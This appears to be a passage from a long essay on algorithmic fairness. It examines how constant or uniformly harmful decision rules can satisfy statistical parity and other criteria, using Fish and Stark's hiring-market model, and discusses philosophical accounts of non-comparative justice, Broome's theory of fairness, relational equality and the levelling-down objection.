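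A lottery isn't necessarily mistreatment. If there are only 420 places and no way to tell the applicants apart, a 42% chance may be the best that anybody can offer them. But the college, or whoever pays for it, chooses the number of places. If there are ten places instead of 420, the college can take six people from group A and four from group B. Both selection rates are then exactly 1%, and at least 410 qualified people go without a place. Having a fixed number of places to fill prevents the college from refusing everyone, but it can still satisfy statistical parity while refusing almost everyone.

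The number of positive decisions can also come from past practice. Kamiran and Calders, for example, keep the overall share of positive decisions close to the share in the data. If an employer has always turned nearly everybody away, keeping that share would continue the practice. Many decisions also have no natural quota, since a parole board, for instance, may release every prisoner who comes before it or none.

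Sometimes a quota sets how many people will be harmed. Foulds and Pan's *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* recounts a satirical thought experiment in which an algorithm selects old people to be turned into food. At first it selects mostly white men, and its designers respond by raising the risk for women and for transgender and non-binary people. If the operators must find a fixed number of victims, they can neither spare everybody nor kill everybody, and parity can only spread the deaths evenly. The satire's broader point is that focusing on a system's fairness can distract people from asking whether the system should exist.

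### Parity as a necessary condition or a warning sign

A defender can also say that fairness requires parity, but that parity was never supposed to guarantee fairness. Or they can treat a lack of parity only as a sign that a rule needs investigating.

Logically, this is a good reply. To refute the claim that every fair rule satisfies parity, a critic needs a fair rule that violates parity. A constant rule satisfies parity, so it can't be a counterexample, however badly it treats people.

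American employment law uses parity as a warning sign. Failing the four-fifths rule generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and Foulds and Pan note that this shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Under the guidelines that set out the rule, a ratio above four-fifths generally does not count as evidence of adverse impact, so passing the test has some value as a defence. Hertweck and colleagues found that the online demonstration of AIF360, a program for auditing models for bias, describes parity as satisfied whenever the four-fifths rule is. Bargh and colleagues note that some legal frameworks recommend comparing the make-up of the people selected with that of the population, which is equivalent to checking for parity. None of these checks would flag a lottery that gave every applicant a 1% chance of selection.

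Critics of parity also deny that it is necessary. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued in his 2016 blog post *approaching fairness* that any paper that adopts parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed", although he granted that parity is reasonable for some applications. He objected mainly that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Foulds and Pan answer that the loss of accuracy is deliberate. People who insist on strict parity generally believe that unfair processes produced most of the differences in the data, and a model that reproduced the data perfectly would reproduce the unfairness too.

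In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examined the arguments against parity made by Dwork and colleagues and later by Hardt and others, and found the case "rather weak". He showed that a decision maker can also game equalized odds and sufficiency, by changing a rule so that it treats people less fairly but still satisfies the criterion. He also argued that parity has a distinctive role. He calls equalized odds and sufficiency "conservative" because perfect predictions always satisfy them, as Hertweck and Räz explain in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (though making an imperfect rule more accurate doesn't always bring it closer to satisfying either). *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) reports that he calls parity non-conservative, meaning that it can force a change in the status quo. This is an advantage if the status quo is unjust.

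Makhlouf and colleagues agree that several criteria can be gamed but think gaming is "particularly easy" with parity. That seems right for most kinds of gaming, since a college can equalize its selection rates just by counting applicants and admissions in each group, whereas equalizing recall normally requires knowing something about who is qualified. Constant rules are the exception, since they satisfy equalized odds as easily as they satisfy parity.

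### When is parity morally required?

Hertweck and colleagues concluded that the most natural general answer to this question is wrong. They divide the path to a decision into stages. People are born with potential and develop it into abilities, and a decision maker then sees evidence of those abilities, such as a CV. Two groups with the same potential can end up with different evidence either because the evidence is biased or because their lives have gone differently. In an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, women have worse credit histories than men. One possible reason is that lenders are more lenient with men who pay late, so the records understate how reliable women are. Another is that women are more often single parents and find it harder to repay.

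This suggests that parity is required if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the evidence is biased or injustice has caused the difference in abilities. Applying this condition requires a theory of justice, since people disagree about which differences are unjust. For instance, some philosophers see no injustice in the advantage children get from bedtime stories, even if the custom is more common in some cultures than in others.

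Hertweck and colleagues then give two counterexamples, neither of which involves biased evidence. In one, factory pollution during pregnancy raises the risk that a child will be born with a painful and life-shortening disorder. Discrimination has kept one group poor, so its members more often live near the factories. A therapy during pregnancy cures the disorder but leaves the child with recurrent migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows which pregnancies need it. If doctors treat exactly those who need the therapy, they will treat the poorer group more often. Nobody has any reason to want a different decision, even though the natural answer would require parity here, because the groups have equal potential and the injustice is plain. To equalize the rates, doctors would have to leave a sick child untreated or give migraines to a healthy one.

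In the other counterexample, rescuers send drones to find people after a flood. One group lives mostly in the crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because of a mild preference for living near their own group and not because of any injustice. A system that maximizes the number of people saved will send most drones to the city, where each one is more likely to lead to a rescue, and the city group may end up with ten times the chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues still think parity is called for, since everyone needs rescuing equally. However, they are less sure of this example and would accept a compromise between equal chances and more lives saved.

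They suggest judging fairness criteria partly by how decisions distribute benefits and harms. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) extends their framework to include the utility of the predicted outcomes.

A constant rule satisfies parity in both examples. The doctors could treat nobody, and every affected child would be born with the disorder. The rescuers could leave all the drones on the ground. Hertweck and colleagues appeal to people's need for rescue. That need is a reason to send the drones at all, as well as to send them evenly, but parity requires only that any drones sent be distributed evenly.

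### Rules that wrong some people and not others

Dwork and colleagues argued that parity is inadequate by giving three examples of rules that satisfy it but are still blatantly unfair to some individuals. The decisions in these examples vary from person to person, so the argument doesn't rely on constant rules.

They call the first "reduced utility". In the minority's culture, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who doesn't know this looks for talent among people with a background in economics. If half of each group has that background and the employer hires all of them, both selection rates are 50%, but the employer has hired the more talented half of the majority and the less talented half of the minority. It meant no harm, and it made the mistake because it ignored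 group membership.

In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", the decision maker does mean harm. A college could admit 240 qualified people from group A and 160 unqualified people from group B, wait for the 160 to drop out, and then argue that places for group B are a waste. Dwork and colleagues say that something similar apparently happens with job interviews. Auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but less care is taken to ensure that firms invite the strongest ones. In a related example from *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), an algorithm accepts 80% of men. To match that figure for women, it uses a constant rule for them only, drawing a random number from 1 to 10 for each woman and rejecting her if the number is 9 or 10.

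"Subset targeting" exploits differences within a group. An advertiser shows an advertisement to the same share of both groups, but chooses minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are very unlikely to. Most people who click will then belong to the minority, so clicking on the advertisement is evidence of a person's group even though seeing it isn't. Foulds and Pan quote a starker case from later work. In a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, a rule accepts all the black men and all the white women. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but the rule accepts no black women or white men.

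In each of these examples, the people who lose out can point to somebody who was treated better for no good reason. The talented engineer can point to a less talented economist with a job, and the black woman can point to the black man. A more detailed comparison will therefore often expose the problem. Equalized odds rules out admitting the 240 and the 160, and applying parity to each combination of race and sex rules out the last example.

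Dwork and colleagues argued that individual fairness would also prevent the self-fulfilling prophecy, but Räz's later paper shows that it doesn't always. Suppose a college scores applicants from 0 to 1. It could reverse the order of applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 and lower all scores above 0.6, so that no two people end up further apart than before. The new scores satisfy individual fairness if the old ones did, but an applicant who had 0.58 now ranks below one who had 0.52. If most applicants in that range belong to one group, the college has mainly put that group's weaker candidates ahead of its stronger ones, which Räz identifies as a way to bring about the self-fulfilling prophecy. Checking whether the order of scores has changed would catch this manipulation.

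If the college refuses everyone, it passes all of these checks, because it treats nobody better than anybody else. The 420 qualified applicants can't complain that the college preferred someone less able or someone from another group. They would have to argue that it should have admitted qualified people regardless of what it did with the rest.

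## How can a hiring market treat every candidate equally badly?

A college that refuses everyone gets no students, but an employer that pays everyone badly still gets workers, and gets them cheaply. Fish and Stark built a small model of a hiring market to show how this can last. In the model, a firm offers every candidate the same very low wage, every candidate accepts, and neither side sees a reason to change.

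### The game

A firm has a job to fill and a candidate needs a job. Each loses 1 if they find no match. The firm offers a wage w from 0 to 3, and the candidate accepts or refuses. If the candidate accepts, the firm gets 2 − w and the candidate gets w − 1. One interpretation is that the job produces 3, the wage determines each side's share, and 1 is subtracted from each share to cover the loss that side would otherwise take. The two payoffs add up to 1, the surplus from the match.

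| Wage | Firm's payoff | Candidate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

At a wage of 0, the candidate is just as badly off as with no job. At a wage of 1, the candidate breaks even, and at 3/2, the candidate and the employer split the surplus equally. Both come out ahead only if the wage is between 1 and 2.

If the candidate refuses, the payoffs depend on the rest of the market. The candidate takes whatever wage is available elsewhere (the candidate's *outside wage*), and the firm hires somebody else at whatever wage that takes (the firm's *outside wage*). Fish and Stark treat both wages as fixed and don't model the other firms.

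A decision function in this market sets the wage offered to each candidate, so a constant function offers everyone the same wage. Because all candidates produce the same surplus, the firm can't justify a low offer by saying that some are worse at the job.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for games like this, each player does as well as they can given what the others do. Fish and Stark describe it as an equilibrium in which everyone's beliefs about the others are correct, even about situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) studies a weaker condition. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does the best they can given their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens. A player can stay wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes, because they never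 see evidence that would correct the mistake.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call a false belief of this kind a "superstition" and explain why some last longer than others. A government that tries a bad policy because of a false belief will eventually see from the results that it was a mistake, but a false belief that stops it from trying a good policy can last longer because there are no results to learn from.

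In one of their examples, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts all its money in the other. The agency's economists conclude that a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if both countries refused, the investor would put money into both, and each country's total welfare, counting the investor's profit, would be 4 instead of 3. The economists never observe this because the two countries never refuse at the same time.

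### Why a wage of zero can last

Suppose the candidate could actually earn 3/2 at another firm, and the hiring firm would have to pay 3/2 to hire someone else. But the firm and the candidate both believe the candidate could get nothing elsewhere.

The firm expects the candidate to accept any offer, so it offers 0. This gives it a payoff of 2, the most it can get from any offer. The candidate gets −1 by accepting and expects −1 from refusing, so refusing seems to gain nothing, and the candidate accepts. The firm expected the candidate to accept, and the candidate expected an offer of 0, so both were right about everything that happened. Neither finds out that refusing would have given the candidate a payoff of 1/2.

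The candidate in this example is indifferent between accepting and refusing, but the result doesn't depend on that. If the firm thinks the candidate could earn 0.5 elsewhere, but the candidate expects to earn nothing there, the firm offers 0.5. The candidate accepts because a payoff of −0.5 is better than the −1 expected from refusing. The candidate is still worse off than at the break-even wage.

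Fish and Stark's Proposition 3.1 gives the general condition:

candidate's estimate of their own outside wage ≤ firm's estimate of the candidate's outside wage ≤ firm's estimate of its own outside wage

If this condition holds, there is a self-confirming equilibrium in which the firm offers exactly what it thinks the candidate could get elsewhere and the candidate accepts. The condition doesn't depend on the true outside wages, so the beliefs can be wrong by any amount.

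Any wage rule therefore has some set of beliefs that will support it. A firm could pay everyone 0, pay everyone 3/2, or pay men 3/2 and women 0. The model shows that uniform mistreatment can persist among self-interested people, but it gives no reason to think this outcome is more likely than the others.

False beliefs about the market can also come true. Fish and Stark point out that if every firm thinks a candidate has no alternatives, no firm will offer that candidate more, so the candidate will have no alternatives.

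### The same rule with correct beliefs

Now suppose both outside wages are still 3/2 but everybody knows it. The firm offers 0 to every candidate, as before. Every candidate refuses, takes a job elsewhere at 3/2 and gets a payoff of 1/2. The firm hires someone else at 3/2 and also gets 1/2. It would get the same 1/2 if it raised its offer to 3/2, so it has no reason to change. This is a case of Proposition 3.2 and is a Nash equilibrium as well as a self-confirming one.

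The firm uses the same rule in both cases, but candidates end up with −1 in one and 1/2 in the other. Fish and Stark conclude that no definition of fairness based only on the decision function can distinguish the two cases. They take this to mean that unfairness is a property of the whole market, including people's beliefs, and that it is hard to put all the blame on the firm.

The conclusion is right about offers. An auditor who looked at the wages people ended up with could easily tell the two cases apart, since wages are 0 in one and 3/2 in the other. But the auditor would have to look at the level of wages, because comparing candidates with one another would show perfect equality in both cases.

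### Blatant unfairness

Fish and Stark define an extreme kind of unfairness, rather than fairness itself, for games with two players who know each other's payoffs. They call an equilibrium *blatantly unfair* to a player if that player's payoff is zero or less, even though the same game has another equilibrium in which both players' payoffs are positive.

A wage of 0 is blatantly unfair by this definition. The candidate gets −1, whereas a wage of 3/2 would give each side 1/2 and would also be an equilibrium if everyone believed that the candidate could earn 3/2 elsewhere. By the same reasoning, any accepted wage from 0 to 1 is blatantly unfair, but a wage of 1.01 is not, even though the firm keeps 99% of the surplus.

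Fish and Stark meant the definition to capture one part of relational equality, the view that equality is about how people relate to one another. They reason that if both sides could have done well and one side gains nothing or ends up worse off, the relationship between them is at fault. The candidate doesn't have to prove they deserve the job, and nobody has to decide which attributes to protect.

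The definition needs a meaningful zero. Fish and Stark assume that zero separates acceptable from unacceptable payoffs for a player, and that both players agree on where that line is. If the candidate's payoff were salary alone, it could never be negative, and working for nothing would count as breaking even.

### How a blatantly unfair rule passes the standard criteria

Proposition 3.4 applies to any two-player game with a blatantly unfair equilibrium. If the firm does to everyone what it does in the bad equilibrium, its rule is blatantly unfair but still satisfies parity. This rule is constant, so it also satisfies equalized odds, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Fish and Stark call this "not a particularly difficult result".

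Constant rules can fail accuracy parity and sufficiency, so those criteria need a different construction. For accuracy parity, we can take one badly treated person and make the decision about everyone else correct if the decision about that person was correct, and incorrect otherwise. For example, if a college wrongly refuses one qualified applicant, the resulting rule is wrong about everyone because it admits all the unqualified applicants and refuses all the qualified ones.

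The same perverse rule satisfies sufficiency. The college refuses all 420 qualified applicants and admits all the unqualified ones, whichever group they come from. Its decision therefore reveals who is qualified, and knowing a person's group adds nothing. In general, Fish and Stark give each true label its own decision and make one of those decisions the bad one.

These constructions prove less than the constant rule does. Fish and Stark call a rule blatantly unfair if it is part of a blatantly unfair equilibrium for at least one person. The proposition doesn't require that a self-interested firm would make the rule's other decisions, and few colleges would want to admit all the unqualified applicants and no one else. With a constant rule in the hiring market, every candidate is in the same bad equilibrium, and the firm profits from all of them.

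Corollary 3.5 combines the results for the hiring market. If the firm offers everyone 0, its rule is blatantly unfair but satisfies statistical parity, equalized odds, sufficiency and individual fairness, and involves neither of the two kinds of discrimination economists most often study.

The corollary assumes that every candidate has the same true label, which is natural in the model because all candidates produce the same surplus. The result for sufficiency depends on this assumption, since a constant rule fails sufficiency when base rates differ. So the corollary shows that sufficiency can fail to detect uniform mistreatment when all candidates are equally good, but not that it always will.

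### Is it discrimination?

The two kinds of discrimination in the corollary are *taste-based* and *statistical*. In taste-based discrimination, an employer treats a group worse because they dislike its members. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Gary Becker proposed the basic model in 1957, and Kenneth Arrow raised the main theoretical objection. He thought the model neglected Darwinian principles, since prejudiced employers pass up good workers and competitors should therefore drive them out. Later models address this objection by assuming that finding a job or a worker takes time and effort. In such a market, the presence of some prejudiced employers can lead all employers to make different offers to equally productive people.

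Statistical discrimination does not require a prejudiced employer. In 1972, Edmund Phelps described an employer who has only an imperfect sign of each worker's productivity, such as a test score, and uses group membership to improve the guess. Two people with the same score but from different groups can then get different wages. The employer's guess can also become self-fulfilling. If a firm is less likely to hire members of one group, those members have less reason to acquire skills, and the group becomes less productive on average.

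Fish and Stark use minimal tests for taste-based and statistical discrimination. A rule passes the first test if there is no direct causal arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and the second if all groups produce the same average surplus. A rule that offers everyone 0 passes both.

That is unsurprising, because both theories explain why employers treat groups differently, and this employer treats everyone the same. Fish and Stark still call the outcome discriminatory. They compare the candidate with an equally qualified person whom everybody believes to have plenty of alternatives, and they allow this person to live at another time or place or to be purely hypothetical. If the firm pays everyone 0, no such person exists in the market. The firm has mistreated the candidates, but calling this discrimination stretches the word's usual meaning.

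The word "discrimination" would fit better if only some candidates suffered from the false belief. Suppose the firm wrongly thought that women had no alternatives and offered 0 only to them. Fish and Stark's test would still find no statistical discrimination, since men and women produce the same surplus. But economists also use the term "inaccurate statistical discrimination" for discrimination that results from employers' mistaken beliefs about groups, and *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) cites earlier work on it. This case would also violate statistical parity, because women and men would get different offers.

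### Would the false beliefs last?

A self-confirming equilibrium lasts only if people don't experiment much. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players, who care about the future and face the same situation many times, will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from normal play. Refusing an offer is one such step. At a wage of 0, a candidate expects −1 whether they accept or refuse, so they expect to lose nothing by refusing. At a wage of 0.5, a candidate who expects nothing elsewhere would expect to lose 0.5 by refusing.

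Each candidate in Fish and Stark's game gets only one offer, so they can't use what they would learn by refusing it. Real job seekers can try more than once and can talk to each other, though someone with rent to pay may not feel able to turn down an offer as an experiment.

Fudenberg and Levine also note that some self-confirming equilibria disappear if players know enough about each other's payoffs to predict how the others would react. In their investment example, an agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would stay even if both countries refused monopolies. A candidate in Fish and Stark's model can't reason this way about other employers, because the model represents the market as a fixed pair of outside wages, with no payoffs.

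There is good evidence that real workers are wrong about their alternatives. Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, compared German workers' beliefs with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10% if they took their outside option expected a change of only 1%. Those in low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere. In the researchers' simple model, overly pessimistic workers stay in low-wage jobs, which gives their employers power over wages.

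This supports the most important assumption in Fish and Stark's story, but the German workers' errors varied widely. Workers based their guesses on their current wage, so people in different firms were wrong in different directions and by different amounts. Jäger and colleagues also found that workers who learned what similar workers earned corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for job search and wage negotiation. Because information can correct these beliefs, mistreatment that relies on them is less stable than mistreatment that relies on a false belief every employer shares and acts on.

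### The same outcome without false beliefs

*Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) developed the argument in a model where people are right about their outside options. It used *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each player's plan to be in their interest in every situation, including those that never arise. Players can still make threats, but only ones they would want to carry out.

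In this model, firms and candidates meet at random and bargain over a surplus of 1. A coin toss decides who makes the first offer, and then they take turns. Each extra round multiplies the payoffs by δ, a number below 1. After a refusal, either side can leave and look for a new partner, at a cost τ to both. All candidates are equally good, and neither side starts with an advantage in bargaining.

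Even so, there is an equilibrium in which the firms expect to keep a share

(1 + δ − 2τ) / (2(1 − τ))

of the surplus from every match. If δ is 0.9 and τ is 0.1, this comes to 1.7/1.8, or about 94%, so every candidate gets about 6%. A candidate who turned down the low offer would face a credible threat in the next round and end up no better off. The same formulas allow the reverse, with 94% for the candidates and 6% for the firms, as well as an equal split. Which of these occurs depends on what people in the market expect of one another.

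Kamp and Fish also studied how bargainers might arrive at such strategies. In a simpler game with two rounds, a firm and a candidate each use a learning algorithm that favours whatever would have worked best so far. Suppose the algorithms work in steps of 5% and the firm begins by offering half. A candidate who starts out willing to accept 5%, and would offer the firm everything in the second round, ends up with 5%. A candidate who starts out demanding 95%, and would offer the firm only about 6% in the second round, ends up with 95%. If every candidate starts out like the first one, they all end up with 5%, and parity holds.

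This result is more robust than the 2022 one because learning the truth about the market doesn't help the candidates. But the 6% share would not count as blatantly unfair under the earlier definition, because Kamp and Fish don't subtract anything for the candidate's need for a job, so the candidate's payoff is small but positive.

### How much depends on the definition

Since the proofs are easy, the argument depends mostly on whether blatant unfairness is a good definition. It gives odd results if the candidate's need changes. Suppose going without a job costs the candidate 1.9 instead of 1. A wage then has to be above 1.9 for the candidate to come out ahead and below 2 for the firm to do so. Such wages exist, so anything up to 1.9 is blatantly unfair. If going without a job costs 2, no wage leaves both sides ahead, and even working for nothing stops being blatantly unfair. So a slightly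 needier candidate loses all protection under the definition. (A defender could say that the firm can no longer meet the candidate's need without going short itself, which is true, but this hardly makes a wage of 0 acceptable.)

The result also depends on how equilibrium is defined, as Fish and Stark acknowledge. Suppose the candidate has no alternatives, the firm can't find anyone else, and both know it. If threats have to be credible, the candidate can't insist on more than 0, so 0 is the only equilibrium wage. No equilibrium is then good for both sides, so nothing counts as blatantly unfair under the definition.

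Under self-confirming equilibrium, the same wage is blatantly unfair, because in another equilibrium the firm wrongly believes that the candidate has good alternatives and pays more. Fish and Stark accept this consequence, though they call it counterintuitive. They don't recommend that firms deceive themselves, and suggest that changing the market conditions may be the remedy.

### Between candidates, or between candidate and firm?

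When the firm offers everyone 0, it gets 2 from each match and the candidate gets −1. Parity and the other criteria in the corollary don't measure this inequality between firm and candidate, because they compare groups of candidates and the firm isn't in any of those groups.

This makes the paper's broader claim, that distributional equality fails, less convincing than its narrower claim about existing criteria. There is a surplus to distribute, and one side has taken more than all of it. If a distributional test included the firm, it would show a gap of 3 between the payoffs. Fish and Stark partly accept this, since they say that blatant unfairness also captures forms of distributional inequality.

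They also concede that a welfare floor would exclude the bad outcome. Making the smaller of the two payoffs as large as possible requires a wage of 3/2, which gives each side 1/2. They say that their reasons for objecting to a wage of 0 differ from those behind welfare approaches, and that the two approaches should give different answers when people disagree about each other's payoffs or are unsure of their own goals. They leave a model of such settings as an open question.

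Their other concession is about scarce jobs. The firm in the main model can employ every candidate at a profit, so it never has to choose among them. Suppose instead that a firm is the only employer, has four jobs for ten candidates, and offers either 3/2 or nothing. The four candidates it hires each get a payoff of 1/2, and the other six each get −1.

For games with more than two players, Fish and Stark count an outcome as blatantly unfair to someone only if another equilibrium would give that person a positive payoff while leaving each of the others either at least as well off as before or with a positive payoff. Giving a job to one of the six would mean taking it from one of the four, whose payoff would fall from 1/2 to −1. So as long as the firm fills all four jobs, the outcome is not blatantly unfair to anyone.

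The remaining question is who gets the four jobs, and parity and other group criteria address questions of this kind. Fish and Stark call this the "natural" setting for such criteria, but add that it may be a better argument for changing the setting through policy than for using the criteria. If there are enough other firms to employ all ten candidates, jobs are no longer scarce, and every firm could again pay everyone too little.

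## If everyone is treated alike, what is the complaint?

If every firm pays everyone too little, no candidate can complain that another candidate did better. The complaint has to rest on something else, and philosophers disagree about what. They also disagree about whether anything improves when a state in which only some people fare badly becomes one in which everyone does. Something could improve in that change even if the resulting state is bad.

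Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and let (100, 50) mean that everyone in one group has a well-being of 100 and everyone in the other has 50. Someone who cares only about equality has no reason to prefer (100, 100) to (50, 50), because both are perfectly equal. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) points out that anyone who thinks (50, 50) is worse needs a reason other than equality, such as that it is better for people to be better off. Someone who cares only about equality would, however, prefer (50, 50) to (100, 50).

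### What people are due

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave one account of the complaint in his article *Noncomparative Justice* (1974). *比较性还是内在性* (王 and 刘, 2019), a Chinese study of the article, explains that Feinberg began from the old idea that justice means giving people their due, and classified kinds of justice by what determines a person's due. Justice is *comparative* when a person's due depends on other people. For example, nobody can work out a fair share of a cake without knowing how many people want some. Justice is *non-comparative* when facts about the person are enough. An innocent defendant is due an acquittal regardless of how other defendants are treated.

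A judge who convicts every defendant wrongs the innocent ones, even though they fare no worse than anyone else. Parfit concludes more generally that treating everyone "equally unjustly" would involve no comparative injustice but would still be unjust in the non-comparative sense.

Not everyone accepts that justice has a non-comparative part. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin reports an exchange with the philosopher John Broome, who held that retributive justice requires sinners to be worse off than saints but doesn't fix how well off either should be. Broome saw no injustice in a world that contains only sinners, all of whom fare well. Temkin objects that a world where everybody leads a wonderful life would then be no more just than one where everybody leads a wretched life, as long as saints were better off than sinners by the right proportion in both. He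 also cites a long tradition, including Kant and W. D. Ross, that condemns punishing the innocent and punishing minor offences severely. For punishment, at least, Temkin seems right, since it would be strange to defend an innocent prisoner's sentence on the grounds that every other innocent person got the same one.

College admissions are a harder case because it is less clear what applicants are due. Suppose a college promises a place to everyone who is qualified, then refuses all 1,000 applicants. It has broken its promise to the 420 who are qualified, but the other 580 have lost nothing they were entitled to, except perhaps an honest reading of their files. Applicants who were treated alike therefore have different complaints. If the college promised nothing and applicants have no right to a place, it may not have denied anyone their due. This account depends on a theory of what people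 are due, and one attraction of statistical parity is that an auditor can apply it without such a theory.

People often describe a non-comparative complaint in comparative words. Parfit quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that under an unequal distribution of resources some people "have been cheated of the chances others have had". Parfit answers that the real evil is that they were cheated of chances *they could have had*. If the trouble were only that others had better chances, one could fix it by taking those chances away from them.

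### Can an unmet claim be fair?

Broome's theory of fairness, which he developed in several works including the article *Fairness* (1990), is about *claims*. A claim is a reason to give someone a good, and it is also a duty owed to that person. An ill person has a claim to see a doctor. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the contrasting example of someone who needs an onion for dinner. They may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped, but they have none on most other people. Broome's theory holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, as summarized in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* (Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, 2014).

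If person i has a claim of strength sᵢ, a fair distribution gives that person

k × sᵢ, with the same k for everyone

Nothing in the formula prevents k from being zero. Broome accepted this. In a passage that Piller quotes, he says that when all candidates get the same quantity of a good, fairness "has been perfectly achieved", even if that quantity is "none at all". (He had in mind candidates with equal claims, but the formula gives the same result for unequal ones.)

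Suppose qualified applicants have claims twice as strong as unqualified ones. When a good can't be divided, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, so the college might give qualified applicants a 60% chance and unqualified applicants a 30% chance. Under the formula, giving everyone a 40% chance is unfair, and so is admitting everyone, because people with different claims get the same chance. Refusing everyone is the only constant rule that is proportional, since twice zero is zero. The weighted lottery violates statistical parity, because it admits 45% of group A and 39% of group B on average.

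Broome thought that claims should be satisfied and, separately, that they should be satisfied proportionally. Only proportionality belongs to fairness, so refusing everyone can be fair without being all right. Piller illustrates this with a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, but not all three. If their claims are equally strong, the only perfectly fair option is to treat nobody. Even a lottery is only the second-fairest option, since one side will get treatment and the other won't. The doctor should obviously treat somebody anyway, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness.

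Piller also has a case in which people prefer equal refusal. Two children can't agree on a Sunday outing, so a parent offers to draw lots, but each child says they would rather stay at home than see the other win. On Broome's theory, this is a valid point about fairness. Most parents would add that it is a poor reason to stay at home, and Broome can agree.

Several philosophers think the theory leaves out part of fairness itself. *To Be Fair Claims Have Amounts and Strengths* lists Hooker, Saunders, Lazenby and Curtis among those who want to include non-comparative fairness, and *How to Be Absolutely Fair Part I* sets out a formal theory of "absolute" fairness alongside the comparative kind. Suppose an employer owes five workers 1,000 each and pays each 100. According to *Distributive Justice*, comparative fairness requires only that people get the same proportion of what they are due, so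 if one gets 10%, the others should too. The employer meets this standard, but by an absolute standard has paid only a tenth of what fairness requires.

Both sides agree that the employer has to pay the other 4,500, so the dispute is partly about what to call the failure. But the name has practical consequences. An auditor whose job is to check for fairness, and who understands fairness as Broome did, would find nothing to report about this employer, so someone else would have to check whether the workers got their money.

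### Standing as equals

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argued that academic egalitarians had come to treat equality as a pattern in the distribution of goods, with the aim of compensating people for bad luck. She pointed out that actual movements for equality had fought hierarchies in which some people dominate, exploit, exclude or demean others. On her view, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions to the other by principles the other could accept. Fish and Stark's definition of blatant unfairness draws on this version of relational equality.

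Applying this to a rule that refuses everyone requires looking at whoever does the refusing. Imagine a ruler who gives no subject a vote. Anderson says that citizens are entitled to equal numbers of votes, and the subjects have that. But they live at the mercy of the ruler's will, which is what Anderson means by domination. As with the firm and its candidates, the inequality is between the ruler and the subjects, not among the subjects.

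For most goods, Anderson asks that everyone have access to enough to stand as an equal in society, not that everyone have equal amounts. In the United States, she says, that includes being able to read English but not a foreign language, and it doesn't include having a doctorate in literature. On this view, whether a uniform refusal is objectionable depends on what it withholds. A doctoral programme that admits nobody this year leaves no one in an inferior position, but a town's only hospital, if it treats nobody, denies people something they need to function as human beings, which Anderson regards as a precondition of functioning as citizens.

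Relational equality also applies to the hiring market in which every candidate accepts a wage of zero. Their agreement is no defence, because Anderson counts private domination as a violation of freedom even when people enter into it by contract. She borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's test that a reason for an economic policy must be one any participant could give to any other. She uses it against the argument that injured miners and firefighters should get no compensation because they chose a dangerous job. The people who use the metal and benefit from the fire protection could not expect the injured workers to accept that argument from them. Similarly, a firm could not justify a wage of zero to its workers by telling them it thought they had nowhere else to go.

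Fish and Stark draw on Anderson for a further criticism of fairness measures. The decision maker usually controls what goes into these measures, including which data supply the labels, which attributes count as sensitive, and who can bypass the automated process. This control gives the decision maker power over the people subject to its decisions, even when those decisions are equal.

Anderson's account has two limits here. First, what counts as "enough" varies with a society's norms, as she says. If nobody in a country can read, illiteracy doesn't put anyone beneath anyone else, so a uniform failure to teach reading looks less serious in relational terms than it should. Food, shelter and medical care are less affected, since people need them whatever their neighbours have. Second, people can treat one another badly without a hierarchy. If the members of a cooperative vote as equals to give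 no one sick pay, a member who falls ill may have a good complaint, but it would be odd to call it a complaint about subordination.

### The levelling-down objection

All these accounts concern the badness of a state, whereas the debate about *levelling down* concerns the change that leads to it. Suppose some misfortune takes two groups from (100, 50) to (50, 50), so that the better-off group loses half of what it had and the worse-off group gains nothing. *Telic* egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so they have to say that this change is, in one respect, an improvement. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection. In his starkest example, if it is bad in itself that some people can see and others can't, then there would be something good about removing the eyes of the sighted, even if this did nothing for the blind.

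Telic egalitarians needn't recommend doing this. Nearly all of them value other things besides equality, and they can say that the loss of sight matters far more. For this reason a critic can't refute them just by saying that levelling down would be wrong. The critic has to say that there is nothing good about it at all. One way to argue for that uses three statements that can't all be true:

1. The outcome (50, 50) is better than (100, 50) in one respect, because it is more equal.
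2. The outcome (50, 50) is not better than (100, 50) for anyone in any respect.
3. One outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.

If statements 2 and 3 are true, statement 1 is false. Parfit defends statement 2. He thinks that, on every plausible theory of what is good for a person, it would not be better for me if other people, whom I know nothing about, were as badly off as I am. Inequality often has effects that are bad for people, such as envy or the power of the rich over the poor, but his claim is about inequality apart from these effects.

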